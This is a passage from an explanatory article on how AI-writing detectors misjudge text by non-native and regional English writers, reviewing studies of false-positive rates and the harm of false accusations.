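The best-known study of bias is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-written, Gizmodo reported, but they made few mistakes about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors made far fewer errors on the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT gave them more sophisticated words, and more errors on the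 American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

Olang cites this kind of research in his support, but it doesn't fit his case very well. The detectors flagged writing with a plain, limited vocabulary, while his teachers rewarded the opposite, so a KCPE essay full of "wow words" might well have passed as human-written.

Newer detectors differ widely in how often they mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Log-rank 100%. The last figure isn't evidence of bias, because a detector that flags everything also flags native speakers' writing. Editing by native speakers didn't consistently make the manuscripts look more or less like AI. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's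 rate to 31.6% but cut that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

The best commercial detectors do much better. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors mislabelled up to 78% of human text. In Pangram's own comparison on texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin, which many universities use, wrongly flagged 1.4% of texts by non-native speakers and 1.3% by native speakers. Pangram's rates were 0.02% and 0.00%. The BBC mentions a Free University of Brussels study in which Pangram and two other detectors wrongly flagged no texts by non-native writers. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from a British education think tank, describes a study with no false positives in 160 student assignments, though a detector that wrongly flags nearly 2% of human texts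 could get that result by chance.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems labelled learners' essays as AI more often than other essays. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of Pangram on ordinary web pages. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, at a setting that had wrongly flagged 1% of standard test texts. The researchers say their method overstates these errors, and a bilingual web page isn't the same as English written by a bilingual person. Still, a low error rate on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

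### Learner English and national varieties

These studies mostly compare native speakers with non-native speakers or learners. This is a poor substitute for comparing writers from different countries, because a Kenyan journalist who has written in English since primary school isn't a learner in the way that many TOEFL candidates are.

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) comes somewhat closer. It tested detectors on essays from an Asian collection, written by 2,569 people, and separated writers who live where English is a second language (610 people) from those who live where it is a foreign language (1,886). Both this difference and the writer's proficiency affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors. But each group can include several countries, and the accuracy scores combine human essays mistaken for AI with AI essays mistaken for human. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for bias in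 detectors, includes a dialect, but it is African American English.

Only one recent test appears to have used English from a major annotation country, and it was very small. Bendo (2026), in *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, gave ten essays by Filipino undergraduates to ZeroGPT and Copyleaks. ZeroGPT flagged five. Bendo writes that Copyleaks also flagged five, but the results table lists only four. Five errors in ten essays are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The test also included no essays from another country for comparison, so the errors may have nothing to do with Philippine English.

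According to the table, the two detectors flagged only one essay in common. If both had been reacting to features common in Philippine English, we would expect more overlap. The students wrote the essays after ChatGPT became available, so some students could have had help from AI, although their instructor checked submission times and earlier classwork.

| Test | Human-written texts | Share wrongly labelled as AI |
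|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | 91 TOEFL essays | 61.3%, average of seven detectors |
| Park and colleagues | Academic manuscripts by non-native speakers | 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector |
| Pangram, own figures | Texts of 300 words or more by non-native speakers | 0.02% for Pangram, 1.4% for Turnitin |
| Bendo | Ten Filipino student essays | 50% for ZeroGPT, 40% or 50% for Copyleaks |

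No comparable figures appear to exist for Kenyan, Nigerian or Indian English. A useful test would be to run the same current detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release in Kenya, Nigeria, India, the Philippines, Trinidad and Britain, matched by subject and the writers' education.

### Why resemblance can't show who influenced whom

Even a clear result from that test wouldn't show why the texts were alike, because the regional-English hypothesis and the shared-source explanation both predict a resemblance. People may also have begun to write like ChatGPT after reading a lot of its output, although this can't explain habits that Olang learned at school.

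If formal Kenyan English would probably resemble ChatGPT's style whether or not Kenyan annotators shaped that style, the resemblance is little evidence that they did. Someone who put the chance at 30% before discovering the resemblance should still put it at about 30%. The lack of contractions in Llama 2's answers is similarly weak evidence of Nigerian annotators' influence, because formal textbooks could also explain it.

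A phrase that is common in Kenya but rare in formal English elsewhere would be better evidence. If an assistant began using such a phrase only after training on Kenyan labels, shared textbooks would be an unlikely cause. The habits Olang lists are much too widespread to rule out that cause, since schools in many countries teach pupils to write topic sentences and link their paragraphs.

Detector errors are even harder to interpret. A detector whose examples of human writing were mostly American might flag a Nigerian essay because it differs from them, even if the essay isn't much like ChatGPT's prose.

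### The harm to writers

It matters to writers how often they are falsely accused of using AI and whether they get a fair chance to answer. It makes no difference to the accused whether ChatGPT got its style from annotators or from textbooks. Olang's client would have been wrong about his proposal in either case.

Even a very accurate detector will wrongly flag some human writers if it checks enough texts. The Commonwealth prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. If people had written all of them without AI, a detector with Pangram's reported false-positive rate of 0.032% would still flag two or three, and one with a rate of 1.4% would flag about 109. Readers who rely on instinct can do much worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a Japanese survey whose participants recognised human writing only 31.5% of the time, although it also cites five experienced users of language models who misjudged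 just one of 300 articles.

Students can face disciplinary action as a result. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) discusses four complaints about accusations of AI use. The body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales published them in July 2025. Three involved international or second-language students, and the reviewers upheld three of the four at least in part. Writers who kept their drafts, as Nazir and Kundizeza did, can show them to an investigator.

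Others change how they write. Global Voices describes a secondary school student in Trinidad whose school limits how much of an assignment an AI checker may flag. Her best work exceeds the limit, so she adds mistakes on purpose and loses marks for them.
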